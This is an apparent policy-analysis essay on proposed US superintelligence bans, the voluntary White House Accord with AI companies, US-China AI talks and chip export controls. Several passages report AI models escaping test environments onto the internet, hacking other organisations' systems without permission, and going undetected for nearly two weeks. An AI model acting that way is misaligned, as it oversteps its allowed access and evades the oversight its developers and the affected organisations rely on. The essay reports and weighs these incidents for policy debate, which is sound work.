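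Resistbot's online petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good answer to people who want to wait for a perfect definition. It is less convincing as a defense of 20-year prison sentences, because courts usually expect a criminal law to make clear in advance what people may not do.

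Reason's objection concerns AI that companies already have. In their September press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both traits are among those the bill forbids, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

This is the strongest objection to the bill's text, and it undermines the distinction between a temporary pause and a permanent ban. If the best current models already have a precursor trait, they will remain illegal after the pause ends. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. His claim about the pause is true of smaller and more specialised systems. For the leading general-purpose models, the sponsors would need either to narrow the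 list of traits or to admit openly that they want those models banned.

Marcus also complained that the bill concentrates on hypothetical dangers and neglects current ones. The sponsors can point to the Hugging Face attack as a real incident. On a call with reporters on September 23, Sanders went further and raised the possibility of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The attack is good evidence that companies can lose track of their own systems, but much weaker evidence that a system could disempower humanity, the danger in the bill's definition.

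Enforcement would be easiest for the computing threshold, since a run of that size ties up thousands of chips for weeks and leaves records. Dangerous abilities are harder to police because a company that doesn't want to find them can test less. Detection is also difficult. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its own agents had done on its own systems, and an outside department would have to do better with less access. The bill would require companies to get permission before they build a system and again before they release it, so they couldn't profit from releasing a system the department hasn't examined. This would do little about systems that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

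Some in the technology industry told Casar that they would not accept a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." He has a point, since drug companies do not approve their own drugs. But this is an argument for regulation in general, and someone could accept it and still want a milder law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, took roughly that view, saying that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary."

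### What would end the restrictions

Marcus suggested that the sponsors borrow some wording from Anthony Aguirre, president of FLI, which was behind the assembly. Aguirre's version lets work on narrow tools continue but allows more powerful general systems only when developers can show "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that the systems are under control. His rule is milder than Sanders's bill in the same way that the declaration already was.

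| Restriction | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The bill's ban on superintelligence | A new act of Congress | Congress and the president |
| The bill's pause on advanced AI | A fully staffed department with clear rules | The department |
| The declaration's prohibition | Broad scientific agreement on safety, and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Aguirre's wording | Proof from the developer of enough control and oversight | An independent authority |

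Aguirre's wording gives companies a reason to do safety research, because success would let them build the system. Under the permanent ban, a company that completely solved the control problem would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the law before it could build the system.

In the ban's defense, repealing it would at least be a public decision by elected politicians. The declaration requires public support but provides no way to measure it, and a vote in Congress is one possible measure. Aguirre's wording leaves the public out, so an expert authority could approve superintelligence that most people did not want. That would be a serious flaw for anyone who, like Sanders, mainly objects to a few people making all the decisions.

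The test for ending the pause is also odd, because it requires a finding that the department has its staff and rules, but not that advanced AI has become safer. A president who disliked the idea would prolong the pause by leaving the department empty. He would do better to fill it quickly with people who would write lenient rules.

### Where the bill stands

The bill appears not to have advanced since its introduction. Cappelletti thought from the start that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. If it did pass both chambers, Trump could veto it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

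Bannon had said on stage that legislation would take too long, and so far he has been right about this bill. The bill allows for delays in the department's rule-writing, because companies would have to stop while the rules were written, but the pause cannot start until Congress acts.

Casar has since turned to a smaller proposal. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. The day before, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. In an interview released on November 11, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even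 win Republican votes.

A narrower bill against recursive self-improvement would have a better chance of passing, partly because AI's growing ability to improve itself was also one of Dario Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill. Reason notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill and is not defined. AI already does much of the programming at the leading companies, so the narrower bill would have to specify how much of the research AI may legally do.

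## Bannon's call for presidential action and the agreement Trump signed

Bannon wanted Trump to act because he thought AI was too complicated for Congress to legislate on quickly. The trouble Sanders and Casar have had in defining superintelligence partly supports him. An executive order wouldn't need a vote in Congress, and Trump could quickly correct a bad definition. But the order would still have to define which systems are too dangerous, and the president's lawyers would find that definition no easier to write.

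### Bannon's record on AI

Bannon was hostile to the AI industry well before the summer of 2026. On *War Room*, he gave regular airtime to Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism, the movement to enhance people with technology or merge them with machines. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book on the subject, *Dark Aeon*, and Allen was later one of the guests in New Orleans. Bannon has told his listeners that a nail salon on Capitol Hill faces more restrictions than the companies building AI, a comparison similar to the one Casar later made with a food truck. In May 2025, Bannon told Axios that job losses from AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

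Bannon's proposed remedies have changed more than his opinion of the companies. He had already signed two calls to prohibit superintelligence and backed a proposal in Congress to halt new data centers, so he does not object in principle to Congress making the rules. He seems to favor executive action mainly because it is faster.

Bannon was vague about what the president should order at home. In the remarks reporters quoted, he named no agency, penalty or limit on what companies may build. The declaration is probably the best guide to what he would accept, since he agreed with at least the spirit of it. But it demands criminal penalties, which a president can't create by order, so the presidential action Bannon prefers would not achieve everything in the declaration he signed.

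### What a president can do alone

With an executive order, a president can direct how federal agencies use the powers they already have, but can't give them new ones.

Trump had already signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

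The developer may also refuse. Trump's order states that it does not authorise any mandatory license or permit for new models. Even if Bannon persuaded him to delete that sentence, companies still wouldn't need a license, because no statute clearly lets an agency require one. The order does direct the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which the Justice Department can do under laws that Congress passed decades ago.

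The government is also a very large customer, and a president can set conditions on what it buys. Trump's July 2025 order stops federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts it. He could similarly refuse contracts to any company that hasn't had an outside safety audit. That would put real pressure on companies that want federal work, but a company could avoid the audit by giving up that work.

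A president can also pressure a single company. The National (2026) reported that the White House had been willing to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic, which refused to remove protections on its technology. Bannon would therefore be relying on a president whose administration has used its power against safeguards.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president stronger tools. It lets the government put its defense orders ahead of a company's other orders and lets it demand information about an industry. President Joe Biden used the information power in October 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety test results. The act would be much more useful for finding out what companies are doing than for stopping them, because Congress wrote it to increase production. One provision might help with a voluntary slowdown, since it lets the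 president sponsor agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Congress must periodically renew most of the act.

Emergency powers work best against foreign targets. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act mostly does not cover an American company that trains a model in Texas for American customers. Presidents also have wide authority over exports of advanced chips. A president could therefore impose Bannon's proposed quarantine of China by order much more easily than rules for American companies, and Bannon wanted the quarantine first.

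If Trump went further and ordered every American company to stop training advanced models, the companies would go to court, where they could cite the steel case of 1952. President Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Trump would need a statute that permits him to halt AI training, and neither of the acts above obviously does.

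Most of what Sanders wants, from the ban itself to the licenses and the new department, would need a new law.

Rules that rest only on an executive order can also disappear quickly. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later, in an order that CounselStack reprints, he told officials to review all the policies, regulations and other actions that had come out of Biden's. Some of the ideas returned in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

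That history is a serious problem for Bannon's plan. If AI is as dangerous as he and Sanders think, the limits on it have to survive a change of president or a president's change of mind. An order might still be useful as a stopgap while Congress works on a bill, but Bannon did not describe it that way in the remarks reporters quoted.

### The White House Accord

Trump used none of these stronger powers. On September 29, 2026, two weeks after the assembly, he invited the leaders of the AI industry to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reported that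 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended the lunch, but Amazon is not among the six companies.

The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons;
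- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways". They did so because Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

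The accord's layers of checks resemble those on a large American company's finances: internal controls, internal auditors who test them, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee on the board. Congress made much of this compulsory for companies in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed with false accounts that its outside auditor had approved. The same law set up a public board to inspect the auditors and made executives certify the accounts personally. The accord has no equivalent law, inspectors or penalties.

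A reporter asked Trump after the lunch whether the accord was binding in any way. "I think it's morally binding, yeah," he answered, according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026). Asked who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI," and went on to talk about the new name.

Trump had changed the name that day in an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and to stop acknowledging the old term. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new label covers the same technology. Trump set no date for agencies to make the switch, but he gave his science adviser until November 28 to send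 him draft legislation with a new definition. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

### The deadlines of December 3

The accord contained no dates. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. The list of companies now includes SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed xAI.

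By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

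The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is a little odd because they may have nothing to audit against at first. They could use that month to improve the standards, but they would then be partly checking their own work. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could each pass a different test.

Still, the companies now have a timetable, which they lacked in September. Anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor, and a company that hasn't will need to explain why.

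### Set against the demands of September 15

| Demand at the assembly | Who made it | What the accord and the timetable contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence | Sanders | No limit on what companies may build |
| Pause advanced AI | Sanders | Monitoring during training, but no halt |
| Pass a law | Sanders | A remark that laws or regulations may eventually make sense |
| Negotiate a treaty with Xi | Sanders | No international terms |
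| Stop AI money going to super PACs that target supporters of AI limits | Sanders | No terms on campaign money |
| Act through the president | Bannon | A presidential agreement, with no order behind it |
| Cut China off from American AI | Bannon | No terms on China |
| Don't make the public bear the risk | Bannon | No terms on bailouts or liability |
| Impose tougher restrictions at home | Bannon | Controls that the companies design themselves |

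Trump acted, as Bannon had asked, but did very little of what Bannon wanted. Sanders got even less, unless one counts the remark about future laws. Of the people at the table, Amodei came closest to getting what he wanted, since he had called for outside audits in his essay two weeks earlier. But he had wanted policymakers to encourage them through regulation, and he told reporters after signing that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded much more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

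Sanders had used the same phrase for the companies' promises to slow down, which he thought inadequate. By his standard the accord is even less adequate, because a company can meet all four of its commitments without slowing down.

Bannon seems to have made no prominent statement about the accord. It put him in an awkward position because he had warned that executives were turning a crisis to their advantage, and two weeks later the president he supports let those executives police themselves. He could not attack the accord without attacking something Trump compared to "a constitution", or praise it without trusting the people he calls oligarchs.

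### The case for and against voluntary commitments

Trump defended the accord by arguing that regulation would hold the industry back. "We can't stifle it," he said of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Someone who takes the dangers more seriously could still defend the accord as the best option available. Congress was not close to passing anything, and a court might have blocked an ambitious order. The accord took two weeks and covered companies whose leaders strongly dislike one another.

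Voluntary commitments can also help Congress prepare a law. Nobody has much experience of auditing an advanced AI model, and Congress would write better rules after seeing a few audits. Financial auditing developed in a similar way, with many companies hiring outside accountants before the law required it.

A public promise may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. This matters particularly to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it has to be careful about what it claims to be doing about those risks.

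The case against the accord starts with the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration collected from AI companies in 2023. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic joined in the first round and Nvidia in the second, which The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* covered. Five of the six signatories of 2026 had therefore already made safety promises to a president, including that outside experts would help test their systems before release. The accord goes further on paper, because it covers training as well as release and involves the board. But the earlier promises did not prevent the incidents of 2026, several of which happened during testing, when the companies were supposed to be paying closest attention.

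The layers inside the company also depend on executives who want to hear bad news. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people doing roughly the job of the accord's internal team, and their warnings didn't change enough. An outside auditor and a board committee might have made the warnings harder to ignore. But they could also have received the same warnings and done nothing, and the accord sets no consequence for that.

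Hiring an auditor costs an AI company very little, but fixing a fault the auditor finds could be expensive if it takes six months and a rival is about to release a better model. The accord calls on the company to fix the fault, but it doesn't require the company to stop training in the meantime or the auditor to tell the government or the public. It leaves the decision to the company, and the president has only a moral claim against the company if it decides badly. Sanders's bill would take that decision away from the company. Bannon's executive action might do so too, but he didn't say what the action would be.

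Trump has become slightly more cautious about the technology since calling the fear of catastrophe a hoax. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on December 4. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

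## China: a treaty to pause or a cutoff of American technology

Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China, and the White House Accord has no terms on it. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence in both countries. Bannon wanted to shut China out of American AI first and regulate American companies afterwards. According to Curi, he told the assembly, "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

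Both men were responding to the worry that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them.

### What a treaty would ask of each country

Sanders described the treaty's aims on stage but not its terms. His bill, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, is the best guide to the terms he might want.

Under a treaty, the United States would have to pause while it was ahead. It would also have to let foreign inspectors into data centers owned by private companies, which hide their methods from one another and would want to hide them from China. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote, a much higher threshold than for an ordinary bill.

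A pause would leave each country roughly where it stands. China would stay in second place and give up its chance to catch up, and Chinese officials might suspect that this was the real purpose. China would also have to open its data centers and account for its chips, including any that Chinese companies had obtained illegally.

The choice of threshold could easily favor one side. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called V3 in December 2024 that came close to the best American models of its day. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of the computing is therefore:

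6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the threshold in Sanders's bill. OpenAI's GPT-4, released almost two years earlier, probably used about twice the threshold. A treaty with the same threshold would have blocked GPT-4 and allowed V3, so American negotiators would probably ask for a lower one, which would be harder to enforce.

### Checking that both sides have stopped

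The sheer number of chips in a large training run would give inspectors more to look for than ordinary software does.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether a country owns enough of them for a large run | Chips from the black market or from factories closed to outsiders |
| Visiting data centers | What the chips are working on | Sites that the country has not declared |
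| Measuring power use | Where large undeclared sites might be | Whether the computers are training a model or answering customers |

The methods work best together, and work better on very large runs. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a company could reach 10²⁵ operations in three months with about 3,200 chips. With cooling, these might draw 4.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. Nobody would find that site from its electricity use alone. A run with 100,000 chips would be much harder to hide.

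An inspector who can see exactly what a company is training can also steal it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the company would keep records of the run. Inspectors could then check that the fingerprints matched the records without taking the model away. The chips would need special software or hardware, and China would have to trust that the Americans who designed it had added nothing else.

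None of this would show what a model can do, so the ban on superintelligence would still require tests of ability. Those tests would face the same difficulties that Gary Marcus raised about Sanders's bill.

Supporters of a treaty look to nuclear arms control, as Casar did when he echoed Kennedy at the assembly. The 1963 test ban treaty is a useful precedent, partly because it banned only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. These were tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. AI training in an ordinary-looking building is closer to an underground test, since it would be hard to verify without inspections.

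A later treaty, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, is more encouraging. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could similarly check what leaves the few factories that make advanced chips. But engineers keep learning to train better models on the same chips, so an AI treaty would need regular revision.

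### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi came to Washington the week after the assembly. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), let alone a pause or a ban. But the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

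It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The July attack on Hugging Face would make a good test case, because a government can't warn another about something its own companies haven't noticed yet.

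The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference matters little for a dialogue, but a treaty to ban superintelligence would need both countries to agree on what the word means.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Cold War offers some support for that view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the nuclear test ban in August, but they had already been negotiating about tests for five years.

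The dialogue became a little more concrete in November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would help a future treaty, because each side would know how the other measures dangerous abilities. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that there was still no commitment to slow down.

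Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Trump also told the other leaders there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

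In public, Xi sounded more open to Sanders's idea than Trump did. In September he said that AI should remain "always under human control", which could have come from the declaration. He risked little by saying so, because he did not offer to pause anything and could be fairly sure that Trump would not ask him to.

### How the chip controls work

Much of Bannon's plan already exists, which gives it an advantage over the treaty. The Biden administration began the current controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them. A company needs a license to export chips above a certain performance level, and the bureau can refuse the license or attach conditions. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there depend on American designs, software and equipment.

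Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200, one tier below Nvidia's best, was still the most advanced chip China could buy in November 2026, according to Bessent, who called this a "very firm line". He also reported a "paucity of orders" for it, as China tries to build its own chips. Bannon's "no chips" policy would end this trade, but Nvidia would lose few sales if Bessent is right about the orders.

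Until November, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them over the internet from data centers in countries such as Malaysia, so the chips never entered China. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers whose parent company is American.

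The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data center or at several linked ones, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so the limit works out at:

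12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

At realistic working speeds, 760 of these chips would need a little over a year to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which Sanders's pause would apply. A Chinese company could use them to serve customers or train smaller models, but they would hardly be enough to compete with the leading American models. Renting chips at several unconnected sites wouldn't help much, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data.

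The Commerce Department hurried out the 132-page rule, skipping the usual public comment and giving companies 90 days to get licenses for pending or continuing sales (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, with writing it. On November 20, Trump went further than the rule, telling reporters "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promising "tremendous penalties", though he said he had not briefed his own officials.

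Bannon's quarantine covers "every aspect of the ecosystem", and the other aspects are harder to control than chips. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a White House memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. One way to copy a model is to ask it very many questions and train another model on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse customers in China, but a customer somewhere else can pass the answers on. American export rules also mostly exempt published research and openly released software. To stop China from using those, the government would have to stop Americans from publishing them.

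### The evidence on smuggling

On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave some of the best evidence for Bannon's claim about "black marketed chips." He told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. His statement carries some weight because it was against his interest. Nvidia sold the chips, and senators were looking for reasons to restrict the company further.

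Huang did not admit any fault. He told the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted its technology or broken the export rules.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom the Nvidia chief had a relationship, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and some of the chips involved may have gone to China. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but the Nvidia chief said he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia is still investigating and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

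The government has been looking at possible diversion since 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and federal agents inspected a site in Singapore the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation and has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia. Investigators have spent two years trying to establish where some large, expensive machines are, even with help from the Singapore police. Inspectors under a treaty would have to locate such machines in China with less help.

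This evidence shows that chips are being smuggled, but not how many. Huang gave no figure in the remarks that reporters quoted, and the $12 billion covers all the reported deals, including chips that may never have left Singapore. If few chips are smuggled, the existing controls are mostly working and Bannon's quarantine would add little. If many are, a stricter rule alone wouldn't be enough, and the quarantine would also need many more inspectors and much better tracking.

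### Would a pause hand China the lead?

Trump and Speaker Johnson objected to any pause because of China. Johnson told CNN that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI, and he called that a threat to every American. NPR quoted the interview in its preview of the assembly.

EconoTimes reported that a group of senators, writing to the Commerce Department on November 12, cited estimates that China's best models trail America's by six to nine months. China seems to be much further behind in hardware. Bessent thought its chips were "probably many years behind". Renting, smuggling and copying may partly explain why China's models are closer to America's than its chips are, as may skilled engineers who get more out of weaker chips. Supporters of a quarantine can argue that closing these routes would widen the gap in models, while sceptics can reply that the gap is only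 six to nine months after four years of chip controls.

If the United States paused alone for a year while Chinese companies kept up their present pace, then by the senators' figures the Chinese would catch up within six to nine months and finish the year three to six months ahead. This probably exaggerates the danger, because companies that learn from American models would have nothing new to copy, and an American pause wouldn't give them better chips. Even so, Johnson is right that a country could lose its lead by pausing alone for a long time.

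Sanders's answer was the treaty, under which China would pause too. Johnson's objection applies to Sanders's bill, which would start the pause in the United States without waiting for Xi, but not to a treaty that works. Sanders would have a stronger case if the bill made the length of the pause depend on what China did.

Sanders also has a reply that does not depend on Chinese cooperation. He believes a superintelligent system would escape human control, so the country that built it first would gain nothing. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that a disaster on that scale would devastate both countries, but disagreed about how likely it was. The argument persuades only people who already think the danger is real, and Trump had just called it a hoax.

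The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic emphasized different risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Dario Amodei, in the essay announcing Anthropic's slowdown, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

Bannon accepted the race argument, but he wanted to cut China off from American chips and models so that the United States could regulate its own companies without losing its lead. This is a coherent answer, and it should appeal to Trump more than a treaty would, because the cutoff protects that lead without slowing anyone at home. Its weakness is that regulation would have to wait until the cutoff was complete, and Bannon did not explain how anyone would know when it was. Smugglers will probably always get some chips through, so an American company that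 wanted to avoid regulation could point to the latest smuggling case and say it was too early to regulate.

### A cutoff and a treaty together

The United States could in principle use chip controls to get a treaty, by offering to relax them if China accepted inspections or threatening to tighten them if it refused. This would work only if the United States were willing to sell the chips and China wanted them. Bannon does not want to sell any, and Bessent's account of the H200 suggests that Chinese demand for the chips on offer is already weak. Nvidia's best chips might be more tempting, but selling them to China before it had proved that it was keeping the treaty would be a considerable risk.

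Trump and Xi have not tried such an exchange. Their Board of Trade, which grew out of the Beijing summit in May, appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that this excludes advanced chips, AI and export controls.

The controls look more promising as a means of enforcement. A treaty that relies on counting chips needs to know where they are, so the customer checks and licenses that stop smuggling would also make the count more accurate. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, and both plans could use those location checks. The threat of losing access to chips would give each country's companies a reason to comply.

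The two plans conflict in the long run. The more completely the United States cuts China off, the more reason China has to make its own chips, in factories that American officials cannot visit. An inspector can trace an Nvidia chip through the company's sales records and perhaps through its software, but could trace a Chinese chip only if China shared its records. A successful cutoff would slow China for some years but make a later treaty harder to verify.

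The more familiar fear is that a cutoff would destroy the goodwill that a treaty needs. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the truce between the two countries. Yet the rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and they still reached an understanding about human control of military AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the two were warm in public and hugged briefly, though the dispute over chips remained unresolved. So chip controls don't rule out all cooperation. But neither side had to give up anything it was known to want to reach that understanding, so it is little evidence of whether Xi would accept a pause and foreign inspectors while the Americans were trying to cut off China's supply of chips.

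In her opening statement at Huang's hearing, Elizabeth Warren both promised to fight for limits on AI development in the new Congress and attacked Nvidia's sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed with her about the chips, saying "that door must be slammed shut", but he also said that losing the AI race was "not an option". Bannon's cutoff probably has many more potential votes in the Senate at the moment than Sanders's treaty, because senators can support the cutoff as a way to win the race, while supporting the treaty means agreeing to stop racing.

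Trump's policy falls between the two plans and satisfies neither man. He talks to Xi about AI without asking him to slow down, and he restricts chips without cutting China off. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its relationship with China, not decouple from it, which is far less than a quarantine. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

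## Jobs and public ownership of AI companies

Sanders told the assembly that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs". He had used nearly the same words in an October 2025 op-ed for Fox News, as Sullivan (2025) reported for Fast Company. The op-ed promoted *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a study by his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where he is the senior minority member. The study estimated that 97 million jobs could be lost over ten years.

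### How Sanders's staff got to 97 million

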